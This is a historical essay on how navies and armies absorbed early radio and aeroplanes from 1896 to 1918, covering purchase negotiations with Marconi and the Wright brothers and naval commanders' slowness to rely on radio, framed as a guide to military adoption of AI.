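# How quickly militaries absorbed early aircraft and radio, and what that implies for AI

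## What it means for a military to absorb a technology, and how long aircraft and radio took

Radio and the aeroplane reached armed forces within about ten years of each other. Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian inventor of the first practical radio system, arrived in Britain in 1896, and several navies had his sets at sea by the end of 1899. Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, and the US Army received one of their machines in 1909. By 1918, the last year of the First World War, armed forces regularly used both technologies in battle. They are now buying artificial intelligence, and earlier inventions are one of the few guides to how soon they will depend on it and how long governments have to agree on limits.

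That record is easy to misread, because a purchase is only an early step in absorption. Absorption is the whole process by which a technology moves from demonstration to routine military use that shapes plans, training and organisation. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian who studied why casualties did not rise in step with the killing power of weapons, called fitting new weapons into tactics and organisation "much more significant than invention of a weapon or adoption of a prototype". The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) reproduces the passage. Dupuy thought that military leaders, rather than inventors, largely set the pace.

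### What early radio could do

Wireless telegraphy, the early form of radio, sent Morse code without wires. When the operator pressed a key, current from a battery ran through a coil that raised the voltage until a spark jumped between two metal knobs. One knob was connected to a long aerial and the other to earth, and each spark sent a short burst of radio waves from the aerial. At the receiver, the waves lowered the resistance of a detector called a coherer, which let current from a local battery power a printer that marked a dot or a dash on paper tape.

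*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes the US Navy's tests of three Marconi sets in the autumn of 1899. Two large warships exchanged messages at up to 36.5 miles. The sets worked equally well in a heavy gale, which no system of flags or lamps could do. But the range depended on the height of the aerial, and a torpedo boat with a low mast could receive at only seven miles. The sets were also slow. Two ships anchored less than 500 yards apart managed about two words a minute, and the Navy's board put the limit for skilled operators at twelve.

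Interference was the worst defect. Whenever a second station within range transmitted, the tape became unreadable. Marconi said he could prevent this but declined to show how. The interference arose because the spark transmitter's signal spread across a wide band of frequencies, and better sets did not soon fix the problem. Howeth explains that in 1907 American naval stations still crowded around a single frequency, where a powerful station drowned out its neighbours. Moving some stations to other frequencies would not have helped, since each spark set put out a second signal nearly as strong as its main one.

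Radio's range grew much faster than its reliability. The magazine Radio Broadcast reported that range grew from eight miles in 1897 to as much as three thousand in 1912, under the most favourable conditions. When the US Atlantic Fleet strung five ships out in a scouting line in January 1906, the best-equipped ship could communicate across 600 miles on a good day, and two others across only about 150. Howeth records that atmospheric noise blocked reception for twelve to fourteen hours at a stretch, and that a cruiser sent one message twelve times without getting an acknowledgement. The admiral in command concluded that he could not count on radio between his scouts and his main force. Five years later, in an exercise that the Naval Submarine League describes, seven American submarines had orders to attack a group of battleships. Three attacked, but the other four never received the radio message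 telling them to begin.

### What an aeroplane could do in 1909

In December 1907, the US Army issued Specification No. 486, which called for an aeroplane that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour and stay up for an hour. The Wrights began their trials in 1908. A crash that September killed a passenger, but they met the requirements in 1909.

The aeroplane was still unreliable after it had met the terms of its trials. In *Kept Alive by the Postman*, Miller (2002) describes how Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois flew the Army's only aeroplane in Texas in the spring of 1910. Foulois had received less than an hour of instruction from Wilbur Wright and had never flown alone. The machine had no wheels, so it needed a launching tower and a track to take off. His longest flight on the first day lasted 21 minutes, and ten days later he stayed up for more than 40. In between, he was repairing damage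 from a bad landing. In April a broken valve wrecked a cylinder and grounded him for eleven days, and he could not fly at all in strong wind. When he took up the smallest enlisted man in his detachment, at a combined weight of 260 pounds, the aeroplane could barely stay in the air, and the flight ended after one minute with damage to the landing skids. Miller mentions flying on only about eight days between 2 March and 12 May.

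An aeroplane of this kind could carry an observer over a hill on a calm day, but not a useful weight of bombs, and no general could count on having it the next morning.

### Six stages of absorption

The passage from a working device to one that a force relies on divides into six stages:

1. **Demonstration**: the armed force sees the device work.
2. **First purchase**: it pays for equipment of its own, if only for tests.
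3. **First standing unit or fitted ships**: the equipment and the people who work it get a permanent place in the organisation.
4. **First combat use**: someone takes it to war.
5. **Written doctrine**: the technology enters the force's official teaching on how it intends to fight and what each arm is for.
6. **Routine dependence**: plans assume that the technology will be there, and commanders would have to fight differently without it.

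Each stage needs its own date because a force can reach one stage without reaching the next. In 1907 the US Navy ordered 26 radiotelephones, which carried speech instead of Morse, for a cruise around the world. According to Howeth, the Navy never used them for tactical signalling as it had intended, put them in storage when the fleet came home, and had no radiotelephones again until 1917. Dating the Navy's voice radio from its first purchase would therefore place it ten years too early.

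Heavy use of a technology can also be a misleading sign that a military has absorbed it. *Some Notes on the Early History of the Radio Division* (Haslett, 1944) reports that the Navy's shore stations sent nearly 27,000 radio messages in the year to July 1907. American admirals were still directing their fleets with flags, for reasons that had as much to do with command as with equipment. The Navy was using radio as a telegraph service that reached ships, and could have fought a battle in much the same way without it.

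The stages also do not always come in order. Italy used aeroplanes in the war in Libya in 1911, a year before it formed a permanent aviation battalion. *Transformation and Innovation* recounts that, between the world wars, the US Navy worked out its doctrine for aircraft carriers in war games before it had a carrier in operation.

### The dates for five powers

The table gives the three middle stages, which can usually be dated to a year. Its radio dates come mainly from Howeth, who reproduces American reports from 1899 and 1901 on which navies were using radio, and from Tworek's *Wireless Telegraphy* (2014), which gives 1909 as the year in which all ninety German warships had it. For the air arms, the "standing unit" is the first aeroplane force with a permanent establishment, such as the Air Battalion of Britain's Royal Engineers.

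Intervals are differences between calendar years, starting from 1896 for radio and 1903 for the aeroplane. Where an entry reads "by", the true date may be earlier, so the interval before it is a maximum and the interval after it is a minimum. A dash marks a date or interval that cannot be fixed to a year.

| Force | First purchase, or system in use | Whole fleet fitted, or first standing unit | First use in war | Years from start to purchase | Years from purchase to fleet or unit | Years from purchase to war |
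|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radio** | | | | | | |
| US Navy | 1902 | 1907 | 1914 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Royal Navy | by 1899 | — | 1900 | 3 | — | 1 |
| British Army | 1899 | — | 1899 | 3 | — | 0 |
| French Navy | by 1899 | — | — | 3 | — | — |
| German Navy | by 1901 | 1909 | — | 5 | 8 | — |
| Italian Navy | by 1899 | — | 1911 | 3 | — | 12 |
| **Aeroplane** | | | | | | |
| US Army | 1909 | 1913 | 1916 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
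| France | by 1910 | 1912 | 1912 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Britain | by 1910 | 1911 | 1914 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Germany | by 1910 | 1912 | 1914 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Italy | by 1910 | 1912 | 1911 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

All five powers bought their first army aeroplanes within about two years of one another, and their first radio purchases were hardly more spread out. The dates of first use in war are scattered and depend a good deal on when each country went to war. Britain took radio to South Africa in 1899 because fighting broke out there that October, not because its army was ahead of others. Tworek finds that the British army came to regard radio as a valid means of communication only by mid-1917, some eighteen years after it first took sets into the field.

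Sources also disagree about what counts as a purchase. For the US Navy, the table uses January 1902, when Howeth says the Navy Department authorised buying eight sets from four European firms for comparative tests. The Naval Submarine League dates the Navy's first purchase to February 1903, from a German company, and Haslett says the Navy ordered 20 German sets after a test report of 23 September 1903. Part of the difference is that Howeth's eight sets were for testing, while the later ones were for the fleet. The two 1903 dates probably refer to the same order, because both sources connect it with fleet exercises. Haslett may have misremembered the date by some months, since he published his notes 41 years after joining the radio office as a clerk in July 1903.

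### How the answer changes with the clock

The US Navy bought its first radio sets for testing a little over two years after its own trials in the autumn of 1899. By that measure, it was quick to absorb radio, even though its officers in Europe thought it was lagging behind everyone else.

If absorption means that the ships had radio, it took nearly eight years. Haslett lists seven ships as fully equipped in 1903, 23 more in 1904, 13 in 1905 and ten in 1906, and according to Howeth, every surface vessel was fitted by the middle of 1907. Fitting the ships took about four of those years, and the busiest year was near the start.

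By a third measure, routine use, the Navy took about fifteen years to absorb radio. That figure is a judgement, because no single order made radio routine. In 1911 a captain complained, in a letter that Howeth quotes, that the Navy had failed to develop or use radio for signalling. Two years later the commander of the Atlantic Fleet accepted radio alongside flags for manoeuvring his ships, and from April 1914 the fleet depended on it during the American occupation of Veracruz in Mexico. The link with Washington still needed a relay ship, and foreign warships offshore caused so much interference that five navies had to take turns transmitting.

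A stricter definition of absorption could put its completion later than 1914. Howeth writes that at the end of the First World War the Navy still treated radio as an extension of the telegraph and the cable, because escorting convoys and hunting submarines had required little else. If absorption means using radio to direct a fleet in battle, the Navy had not finished after nineteen years.

Changing the start date has nearly as much effect. *Beyond Marconi* (Bruton, 2012) dates Marconi's arrival in Britain to 1896. Counting from then adds three years to every figure. Counting from the first purchase in 1902 instead subtracts about three years, so reaching routine use took about twelve years. Two careful writers who agree on every event could therefore report that the same navy needed two years or eighteen.

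The aeroplane followed the same pattern. The US Army got its first aeroplane a little under six years after the Wrights' first flights in December 1903. Italian pilots flew the first missions in a war about eight years after those flights. The US Army had a standing squadron after a little over nine years, and that squadron went on campaign after twelve, in Mexico in 1916. Tworek describes how, by July 1918, the Allies were using radio at Le Hamel in France to coordinate aerial observation with tanks, infantry and artillery in one attack. If that battle marks routine dependence, the aeroplane took between fourteen and fifteen years to reach it, close to the figure for American naval radio.

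The match is weaker than it looks because 1903 is a doubtful starting point. Few people saw the early flights, and many doubted the reports. The US Army's purchase came only three years after the first public flight in Europe, in the autumn of 1906. That is about the same as the gap between Marconi's arrival in Britain and the first navies' use of his sets. Someone arguing that the Army was slow could instead count eleven years from 1898, when, as Miller notes, it began paying for an earlier flying machine that never flew.

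The end date is also uncertain. Le Hamel shows that armies depended on aircraft for observation, a use already foreseeable with the fragile machines of 1910. But in 1918 there was still no agreement on whether aircraft should also have their own mission and a separate service to carry it out. If absorption requires settled doctrine, it continued through the 1920s and 1930s.

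## How armies and navies decided on a first purchase

To get its first radio or aeroplane, an armed force had to make a deal with an inventor, whose secret would lose much of its value once other people understood it. The officers had to decide whether the device worked, usually without having seen anything like it, but the more the inventor showed them, the less reason they had to pay him. The Royal Navy took about a year from its first large trial of Marconi's sets to its first large order. The US Navy took more than two years from Marconi's offer to its first order, which went to his competitors. The US Army signed a contract with the Wrights three years after the brothers first offered it an aeroplane.

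### The Langley grant and the offers of 1905

The US Army had funded work on a flying machine before the Wrights wrote to it. Samuel Langley, Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model in May 1896. From late 1898 the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which investigated new weapons, gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man. The Board paid for the work whether or not it produced a flying machine.

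The project went badly, according to Miller. Langley insisted on secrecy, so the Army could not inspect the work properly. He spent most of the grant on a houseboat, turntable and catapult to launch from, and a subcontractor failed to deliver a satisfactory engine on time. The finished machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights' first flights. Congressmen accused the War Department of wasting public money. Inventors and cranks who had heard about the grant wrote to ask for their own, and the Board kept stock paragraphs for its replies.

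The Board sent the Wrights the same stock paragraph twice, in letters that Fred Kelly, a biographer sympathetic to the brothers, reproduces in *The Wright Brothers*. On 18 January 1905 the brothers wrote to Robert Nevin, the congressman for their home town of Dayton, Ohio. They reported 105 flights during 1904, the two longest lasting five minutes. They offered either to supply machines to an agreed specification or to sell everything they had learned, with a licence to their patents. The Board's president replied that it did not finance experiments and that the machine had apparently not reached "the stage of practical operation".

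Accounts differ on how the letter reached the Board. Kelly writes that Nevin forwarded it to the Secretary of War, who passed it on. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*, Nevin was away and his staff sent it to the Board by mistake, without a covering note. A missing note might help explain the first refusal but cannot explain the second, because the brothers wrote to the Secretary of War themselves in October.

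By October 1905 the Wright brothers had flown 24 miles in 38 minutes. They proposed that the US Army accept a machine only after trial flights, the shortest to be 25 miles at 30 miles an hour, and that the price depend on how well it flew. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification again declined to give financial assistance, and asked for a price, a delivery date and drawings detailed enough to show whether the machine was practicable. The Wrights answered that they wanted no assistance, and asked what performance the Board would require. On 24 October the Board resolved not to set any requirements until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

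The brothers had good reason to withhold drawings, since they did not yet have a patent. The Board's position is harder to defend. Miller finds its coolness unsurprising after Langley and thinks the brothers approached the War Department clumsily, which is a fair account of what happened in January. In October, however, the Board turned down an offer under which it would have paid nothing for a machine that failed. It could also have sent an officer to Dayton, where an electric railway and two roads ran past the field and farmers had watched the flights.

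### Why Britain and France did not buy

The British approached the Wrights before the brothers had contacted Washington. Lieutenant Colonel John Capper, who worked on military aeronautics, visited Dayton in October 1904 and asked for a proposal. In March 1905 the brothers offered the War Office a two-man scouting machine for £500 per mile of its longest trial flight. The War Office would not have to buy it if it flew less than ten miles. In October they raised that minimum to fifty miles. If the rate per mile stayed the same, an acceptable machine would have cost at least £25,000, or about $125,000.

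The War Office wanted its military attaché in Washington to see a flight before Britain agreed to buy. The Wrights offered him witnesses instead, but he replied that his superiors already had plenty of descriptions from people who were supposed to have seen one. The brothers would fly only after Britain had signed an agreement to buy if the machine performed as promised, and neither side gave way. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to the engineer who was the brothers' friend and adviser, Wilbur said the price was a smaller difficulty than "overcoming incredulity" without showing so much that the machine looked easy to copy.

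In 1906 the Wright brothers asked Britain for $100,000 for one machine with instruction, and another $100,000 for the data needed to build more. A new attaché who visited Dayton that August thought highly of the machine but considered the price too high. Britain declined in December. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* attributes the refusal to the price and to Britain preferring to spend the money on its own aeroplane research. According to Kelly, the Wrights suspected that the British had mainly wanted to keep informed and were in no hurry for a machine that would end their islands' isolation. The 24 letters the two sides exchanged in 1905 and 1906 are consistent with both explanations.

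France came closer to buying. On 30 December 1905 Arnold Fordyce, representing a private group that planned to give an aeroplane to the French military, signed a contract with the Wrights to buy one for $200,000. The group was to put $5,000 in escrow by early February and the rest by 5 April, after which the Wrights would travel to France and fly. If the rest did not arrive, the brothers would keep the $5,000. The deposit gave them some assurance that a buyer was serious before they showed him anything.

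A French commission, which included an army engineer, arrived in Dayton in March 1906 and asked for a demonstration. The Wrights instead offered witnesses and photographs, as they had to the British. Unlike the British, the commission accepted this evidence, and it recommended the purchase. But France had been in a hurry because of its dispute with Germany over Morocco, and by then the crisis had passed. The French government asked for another year of its exclusive option and a guarantee that the machine would reach 600 feet. The Wrights refused, and the talks ended. The French believed the Wrights' claim without having seen a flight, but did not think the machine worth $200,000 in peacetime.

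### Specification No. 486

Friends of the Wrights reopened the matter in Washington in 1906. The Board's new president, Brigadier General William Crozier, told a senator that the Board would consider any proposal from the brothers. The brothers thought they had been snubbed often enough and would not write first. As late as 8 January 1907, the Board told another correspondent that its policy on "flying machines" would not change (*Letter from Samson W. Fuller to John H. Lorimer*, 1907).

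The Board acted only after the President intervened. Early in 1907 members of the Aero Club of America, a society of wealthy enthusiasts, brought the invention to the attention of Theodore Roosevelt, who told his Secretary of War, William Howard Taft, to investigate. Taft passed the order to the Board, which resumed its correspondence with the Wrights in May. The Air Force Historical Studies Office's *The United States Army Air Arm. April 1861 to April 1917* (1985) reports that the brothers asked for $100,000 for a machine and the training of one operator, which the Board did not have and could get only from Congress. The Board consulted Brigadier General James Allen, the Chief Signal Officer, who thought the Wrights' machine unsuitable for military use and recommended a type of helicopter.

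Wilbur appeared before the Board in person on 5 December 1907. He explained that the $100,000 had included "the disposal of certain secrets", and that he and Orville would now supply a two-man machine for $25,000 and additional ones for $10,000 each. Eighteen days later Allen issued Signal Corps Specification No. 486, inviting anyone to bid.

Besides speed, load and endurance, the specification also covered use in the field. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486* (2002) reprints much of the text. The machine had to carry fuel for 125 miles, land on unprepared ground without damage and be ready to take off again at once. Soldiers should be able to pack it in army wagons and assemble it in about an hour, and "an intelligent man" should be able to learn to fly it in a reasonable time. The maker would pay for the tests and train two men at no extra charge.

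The payment terms put nearly all the risk on the seller. Each bidder had to deposit a certified cheque for a tenth of his price. The Army would average the speeds from three trials, pay less for a machine that flew between 36 and 40 miles an hour, and reject anything slower. The Board also told the Wrights that it might let bidders keep features of their machines confidential. Officers could now judge an aeroplane by timing it over a measured course, so they no longer needed the drawings that the Board had demanded in 1905.

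Newspapers ridiculed the Army for asking too much, and one aeronautical magazine predicted that nobody would bid. Forty-one proposals arrived, of which three complied with the terms:

| Bidder | Price | Promised delivery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wrights | $25,000 | 200 days | Accepted on 2 August 1909 |
| A. M. Herring, New York | $20,000 | 180 days | Brought an engine and part of a biplane; the Army cancelled the contract in 1909 |
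| J. F. Scott, Chicago | $1,000 | 185 days | Withdrew for lack of money |

The officers wanted the Wrights, who had submitted the highest bid and were the only bidders known to have flown. The Board accepted all three bids to avoid choosing between them. It had money only for the two cheaper ones, so Allen went to Roosevelt, who approved $25,000 from a fund that Congress had voted during the war with Spain. The Army never had to spend it, because the crash of September 1908 delayed delivery until a new appropriation was available. In the final trial Orville averaged 42½ miles an hour, which earned a bonus of $5,000. This brought the Army's payment to $30,000, which was $20,000 less than it had given Langley. The other two aeroplanes were never delivered, and the Army paid nothing for them.

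The competition was partly a formality, because the officers had written the terms around what Wilbur had told them the Wrights' machine could do. To write such a specification, a buyer needs someone who knows roughly what is possible, and in 1905 the Board had turned down the chance to find out.

The Wrights also used the sale to seek other buyers. On 10 April 1908 they wrote to the War Office in London and mentioned that the US government had just signed a contract with them (*Wright Brothers 1908*, published by Britain's National Archives). They offered to build machines for Britain, or to let the government build its own under their British patent and pay royalties, instead of asking it to buy their secrets as they had before.

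### An inventor inside the Royal Navy

The British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, was better prepared to judge Marconi's radio than any government was to judge the Wrights' airplane, because one of its own officers had built a radio. According to Bruton, Captain Henry Jackson, a torpedo specialist, wanted a way for ships to tell friendly torpedo boats from hostile ones. He took command of the torpedo school HMS Defiance in January 1895, had a crude set working by December and sent his first Morse signals on 20 August 1896. Eleven days later he met Marconi at the War Office, and they found that they were working along similar lines.

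Jackson said he thought Marconi's system was better than his own. He also told Marconi what it still needed for use at sea, including protection from wet and the shock of gunfire. In return, Marconi helped him with his own apparatus, and in May 1897 Jackson's set sent signals over about three miles. The Admiralty's Signal Committee still worried that the sparks or waves might ignite gunpowder aboard. It consulted the physicist Lord Kelvin and the Post Office's chief engineer, William Preece, who saw no real danger. Jackson's successor at the school persuaded the Admiralty to pay for further experiments.

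In July 1899 the Navy put Marconi's sets on three ships for its summer manoeuvres. Jackson commanded one of them, with Marconi on board. The ships exchanged messages over sixty to seventy miles. The Admiralty still hesitated to buy the system. It objected to the royalty of £250 a set and to the lack of privacy, since any receiver in range could pick up the signals. It ordered one set for further tests and had Jackson supervise the building of the Navy's own sets.

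On 4 July 1900 the Admiralty ordered 32 sets from Marconi, and by November it had put 26 of them on ships and six at coast stations. It had also received 19 sets of Jackson's design. Bruton first says that all 19 went aboard naval vessels, then that 13 went to operational ships and six to the torpedo schools. Both can be right if the first count includes the schools' ships.

Jackson's sets were worse than Marconi's, and reached only about 25 miles in the manoeuvres of 1900, but they helped the Admiralty bargain. It could keep some ships supplied without Marconi, and it considered using Jackson's earlier experiments to challenge Marconi's patents. The two sides signed an agreement in February 1901, with a royalty of £100 a set.

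A year later the Admiralty tried to buy much more. After Marconi told Jackson that a liner had received signals more than 1,500 miles from the transmitter, the Admiralty asked the company to reserve long-distance radio for Britain. The company wanted £75,000 a year. The Admiralty refused to pay that much for a partial monopoly whose secret might leak, especially since the company already had contracts with the American and Italian governments.

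In July 1903 the Navy settled for an ordinary licence. It could use Marconi's present and future patents for eleven years for £20,000 at the start and £5,000 a year. Excluding equipment and some overdue royalties, the eleven years would cost £75,000, the same as one year's exclusivity. The Navy could still buy from other makers, but it could use Marconi's apparatus to communicate with other companies' systems only in war or an emergency.

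### The US Navy and Marconi's terms

The US Navy asked Marconi's company in 1899 for the price of two radio sets. The company refused to sell only two and, in a letter of 2 September that Howeth reproduces, offered a demonstration, after which the Navy would have to equip at least 20 ships and pay £2,000 (about $10,000) a year. The Navy understood that the sets themselves would cost another $10,000.

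When Marconi demonstrated his system to American officers that autumn, he withheld his device for preventing interference, saying that he had not finished patenting it and had brought too little equipment. Lieutenant John Blish, one of the observers, reported that Marconi and his assistants sometimes gave answers that appeared "intended to mislead". The Navy's board of officers still recommended a trial of the system. On 1 December Rear Admiral Royal Bradford, whose Bureau of Equipment would have to pay for it, recommended adopting the system but warned that his budget could not cover the cost.

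Within days Bradford had changed his mind, and newspapers reported that he thought the price high and planned to assemble sets from parts. Howeth found no record of the discussions, but suspects that the Secretary of the Navy told Bradford he could not commit money Congress had not voted. The Navy gave a firmer legal reason in 1902, when it reported that it could not lawfully promise payments beyond a single fiscal year. That rule would have ruled out an annual royalty of any size.

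The Navy spent the next two years in what Howeth calls "watchful waiting", hoping that better equipment would make up for the lost time. In October 1901 it recalled Commander Francis Barber, a retired officer living in Paris, to study European radio. By December he was urging the Navy to stop wasting time. He believed it was the only navy in the world not hard at work on radio. He recommended buying two sets from each of the main makers, since each would send its best in the hope of a large order.

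The eight test sets of 1902 came from two German and two French firms. One of the German firms, Slaby-Arco, tried to raise its price from 6,000 to 7,000 marks a set and to charge for a second engineer's travel. When the Navy threatened to cancel, the firm restored the old price and sent its engineers free. At that price the eight sets cost about $11,200, or $1,400 each. Under Marconi's terms of 1899, a set would have cost $1,000 in the first year and $500 each year after that, so the German and French sets would have been cheaper by the second year.

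The Navy sent Lieutenant J. M. Hudgins and two enlisted electricians to Europe to learn to use the equipment, and Hudgins came back distrustful of what makers published. No system he saw worked entirely satisfactorily, and messages commonly had to be repeated four or five times. He ranked Marconi's system first, ahead of the four that the Navy had bought. Marconi's company still refused to sell to the Navy and would only lend it two sets for comparative tests. By the end of 1902 the Navy had twelve pieces of equipment from six makers, including two full sets from the American inventor Lee De Forest and two receivers from another American firm, but none from Marconi.

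Howeth thinks the breakdown with Marconi ultimately helped the US Navy, because it left the Navy free to encourage competing makers. The British contract partly supports him, since it banned communication with rival systems, a restriction the US Navy avoided. But the Royal Navy had radio on 26 ships from Marconi alone more than a year before the US Navy ordered its first test sets, and it kept the right to buy elsewhere. In the opinion of the US Navy's own expert, waiting had still not produced a better system than Marconi's by 1902.

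### When the same conditions had the opposite effect

Jackson's knowledge clearly helped the Admiralty buy radio, but having an expert in the service did not always speed up a purchase. Allen, the US Army's senior officer for such matters, advised against the Wrights' aeroplane in 1907. The US Navy's electrical specialists favoured Marconi in 1899 and again in 1902, but the Navy bought from others. Britain's own aeroplane research gave it a reason to refuse the Wrights, although Jackson's research had helped it deal with Marconi. Unlike the other experts, Jackson had a working substitute, so the Admiralty could bargain over the royalty without giving up radio in the meantime.

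Publicity had helped Marconi in 1899, but public trials could also put buyers off by exposing radio's worst defect, interference. In the autumn of 1901 three groups tried to report a series of yacht races off New York by radio, and an American firm without a press contract set out to jam the others. Its engineer sent dashes lasting many seconds, which he could read through the noise but his competitors could not. When the yachts crossed the finishing line, he put a weight on the transmitter key so that it transmitted continuously, and sailed home. A naval officer watched the races, and the Bureau of Equipment concluded that no company had overcome interference and that it should not adopt any system yet.

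Langley's failure probably explains the tone of the Board's letters better than it explains the date of the Army's purchase. Britain and France had not paid for Langley's machine, and they did not buy from the Wrights in 1905 or 1906 either. The Wrights asked all three governments for a high price and would not fly for them until they had signed a contract.

Shifting the risk to the seller helped the US Army in 1908, but the Wrights had offered similar terms to two governments in 1905 without success. Such terms protected the buyer's money but not an official who feared, understandably after Langley's failure, that he would look foolish for signing a contract with two bicycle makers who said they could fly. By the end of 1907 the President had asked for an investigation and the Aero Club had endorsed the brothers, so an official risked less embarrassment by signing a contract. When a device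 was cheap, the buyer could take the risk itself, as the US Navy did when it paid for eight radio sets knowing that it might reject them all.

Secrecy did the most harm when it concealed whether a device worked. The Admiralty bought from Marconi while he was still keeping his methods secret, because Jackson had seen the sets work at sea. The US Army let the Wrights keep technical secrets once they agreed to fly. But when Marconi said he had a device to deal with interference, American officers had only his word that it existed, and they left the trials believing that interference was unavoidable.

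Buyers wanted a monopoly as well as sellers. In June 1905 Chanute warned the Wrights that Britain would probably insist on absolute secrecy and forbid them to take out patents (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). France's talks with the brothers ended partly because it asked for a longer exclusive option, and the Admiralty negotiated for months in 1902 without managing to reserve long-distance radio for itself. The purchases that went through were more modest. The Royal Navy took a licence that left Marconi free to supply others, and the US Army bought one aeroplane from inventors who were also looking for customers in Europe.

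## How commanders' authority slowed radio at sea

By the middle of 1907 every surface ship in the US Navy had a radio, but no commander used it to manoeuvre his ships. Admirals still did that with flags. Operators used the sets for weather reports, arrival times, supply requests and many private messages, and some captains shut the radio down once they were at sea.

Historians have explained the Navy's slow adoption of radio in two ways. Douglas (1987), in *Inventing American Broadcasting, 1899-1922*, argues that the Navy resisted an invention that threatened its officers' independence. Howeth, a retired naval captain, also criticises the officers in his official history, but he records in detail how sets interfered with one another, lost contact for hours and took too long to change frequency. With equipment that poor, a sensible admiral might have kept using signal flags even if radio had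 not threatened his independence.

### What a captain stood to lose

Before radio, nobody could give a captain new orders once he was out of sight of land. By 1890, according to Douglas, most ports had a telegraph or cable connection, so a squadron commander could be in close touch with Washington while in harbour, but he still acted independently at sea. American warships usually cruised alone and seldom practised manoeuvring together, and the Navy had no permanent fleet trained to act as one until 1907. The Navy Department was divided into eight bureaus, and the Bureau of Equipment, which bought the radios, also bought coal and hammocks and had no authority over tactics.

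Radio could extend telegraph contact to ships at sea. George Clark, who became the Navy's first civilian radio expert in 1908, recalled that close contact with Washington would have "completely wiped out" a captain's traditional power to do as he thought best (quoted in Howeth, 1963, *Early Usage of Naval Radio*). Captains often told the radio room to shut down and not to acknowledge calls from shore.

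Captains who kept their sets running mostly left them to the enlisted operators. Clark remembered that these men sent whatever they pleased, including love messages that the nearest shore station passed on by telephone. They also rearranged the equipment as they liked, he recalled. Many officers knew too little to supervise them. One complained that nobody could tune an aerial while its strings were loose, and an ensign got his first radio posting because he could play the piano. According to Douglas, a flag lieutenant had the aerial wires moved to line up with the rest of the rigging. When told that this made the set nearly useless, he replied that he cared about the ship's appearance, not radio.

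Clark was not a neutral witness. He had made radio his career, and he joined the Navy only in 1908. Howeth and Douglas both quote the same passage of his on captains' independence, so their agreement adds little evidence. A comparison with the shore stations gives his account some support. In August 1904 a board appointed by President Theodore Roosevelt recommended that the Navy run the government's coastal radio. Howeth points out that the officers in charge of naval yards already took orders from Washington by telegraph, so radio did not reduce their authority. They gave their operators set tasks at set hours and supervised them closely. In the three years after the board's recommendation, the coastal stations began regular broadcasts of time signals, storm warnings and reports of icebergs and wrecks, while the fleet found hardly any new use for its radio sets.

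Admirals kept using flags because they doubted that radio signals would be received. In clear weather, an admiral could see when every ship had understood a flag signal, whereas a radio signal was a sound in a cabin with poor connections to the bridge. *Early Growth of Naval Communications* (Howeth, 1963) explains that most officers also believed enemy fire or the blast of their own guns would soon bring down the large aerials. Fear of control from Washington cannot explain the admirals' preference for flags, because directing their own ships by radio would have given them more control over those ships.

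The captains' independence made those doubts worse. Captains who wanted to avoid Washington could shut down their sets without telling the officer in command of the group, and even operators could do the same. An admiral who sent an order by radio therefore could not be sure that anyone was listening, which helped to make radio useless to him.

### The exercises of 1906

In January 1906, Rear Admiral Robley Evans, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, made the Navy's first attempt to train for scouting by radio. While his fleet was sailing from Virginia to the Caribbean, he ordered a practice search for a floating dry dock that had recently left under tow for the Philippines. He placed the Illinois, Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Colorado and Maryland in a line stretching east from his main force. The distance between them varied with how well neighbouring ships could hear one another.

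Late on 19 January the Maryland, at the far end of the line, picked up a message for Washington from the Glacier. The Glacier, the flagship of the towing party, was 640 miles further east. The Maryland relayed the message through the Illinois to the battleship Missouri in the main force. The Missouri signalled it visually to Evans's flagship, the Maine, which tried to pass it to a shore station but got no acknowledgement. About 40 hours later the line relayed another message from the Glacier, and the Maine broadcast it to the shore. The line passed on only those two messages from the Glacier, although the Maryland could hear that ship fairly well for several days.

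Evans reported that radio was too uncertain for scouting and blamed atmospheric noise and differences in power between the sets. But the Maryland had the longest range with only 1.25 kilowatts. The West Virginia, with 3.5 kilowatts, probably reached about half as far, and the Colorado, with 2 kilowatts, about a quarter as far. Howeth suspects that the more successful ships had tuned their sets more accurately to the shared frequency, and that some had abler operators or better supervision. Hurried operators also sent positions and courses as numerals instead of spelling them out, and got them wrong.

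Much of the trouble that looked like equipment failure therefore came from poor handling. The Bureau of Navigation, which trained the Navy's men, had seen no reason to give radio operators more than ordinary signal training. Evans suggested putting two ships at each point on the line and keeping the main force nearby, which would have tied up more ships without making the operators any more skilled.

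A month later the fleet practised fighting under radio jamming. Six battleships played the Russian squadron that had tried to escape from Port Arthur in 1904, and four cruisers played the Japanese. Two of the battleships had orders to jam the cruisers' signals. Their sets overheated at full power and cracked their condenser plates. The crews made repairs with sheet zinc, tinfoil from tobacco packages and spare window glass from the pilothouse, and between them they kept one transmitter running almost continuously.

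The jammers could stop the Maryland from receiving from within a few miles, but the other cruisers could usually still read its messages. The review afterwards concluded that the jamming had failed and that the cruisers had reported the battleships' changes of course and speed. Since the jamming sets were in poor order, the exercise did not prove that radio would withstand jamming by a determined enemy. There was still good reason to hold another exercise, but the fleet instead stopped training for scouting by radio. It also did not try to manoeuvre by radio that year, although it had had written procedures since 1904.

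In April 1906, even a weak radio on the cruiser Chicago proved very useful once somebody took charge of it. The ship had just left San Francisco when an earthquake struck the city and cut its telegraph lines. The Chicago's radio reached less than 100 miles, and most of the ship's officers kept away from it because it belonged to the admiral's staff. The admiral ordered the ship back to port and put Stanford Hooper, a junior officer and former railway telegraphist, in charge of the city's outgoing telegrams. Army lines and messengers brought the telegrams to the dock, and the ship relayed them to a naval station with a working telegraph connection. In about two weeks, the Chicago sent and received more than 1,000 messages.

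### Twenty-six radiotelephones in forty days

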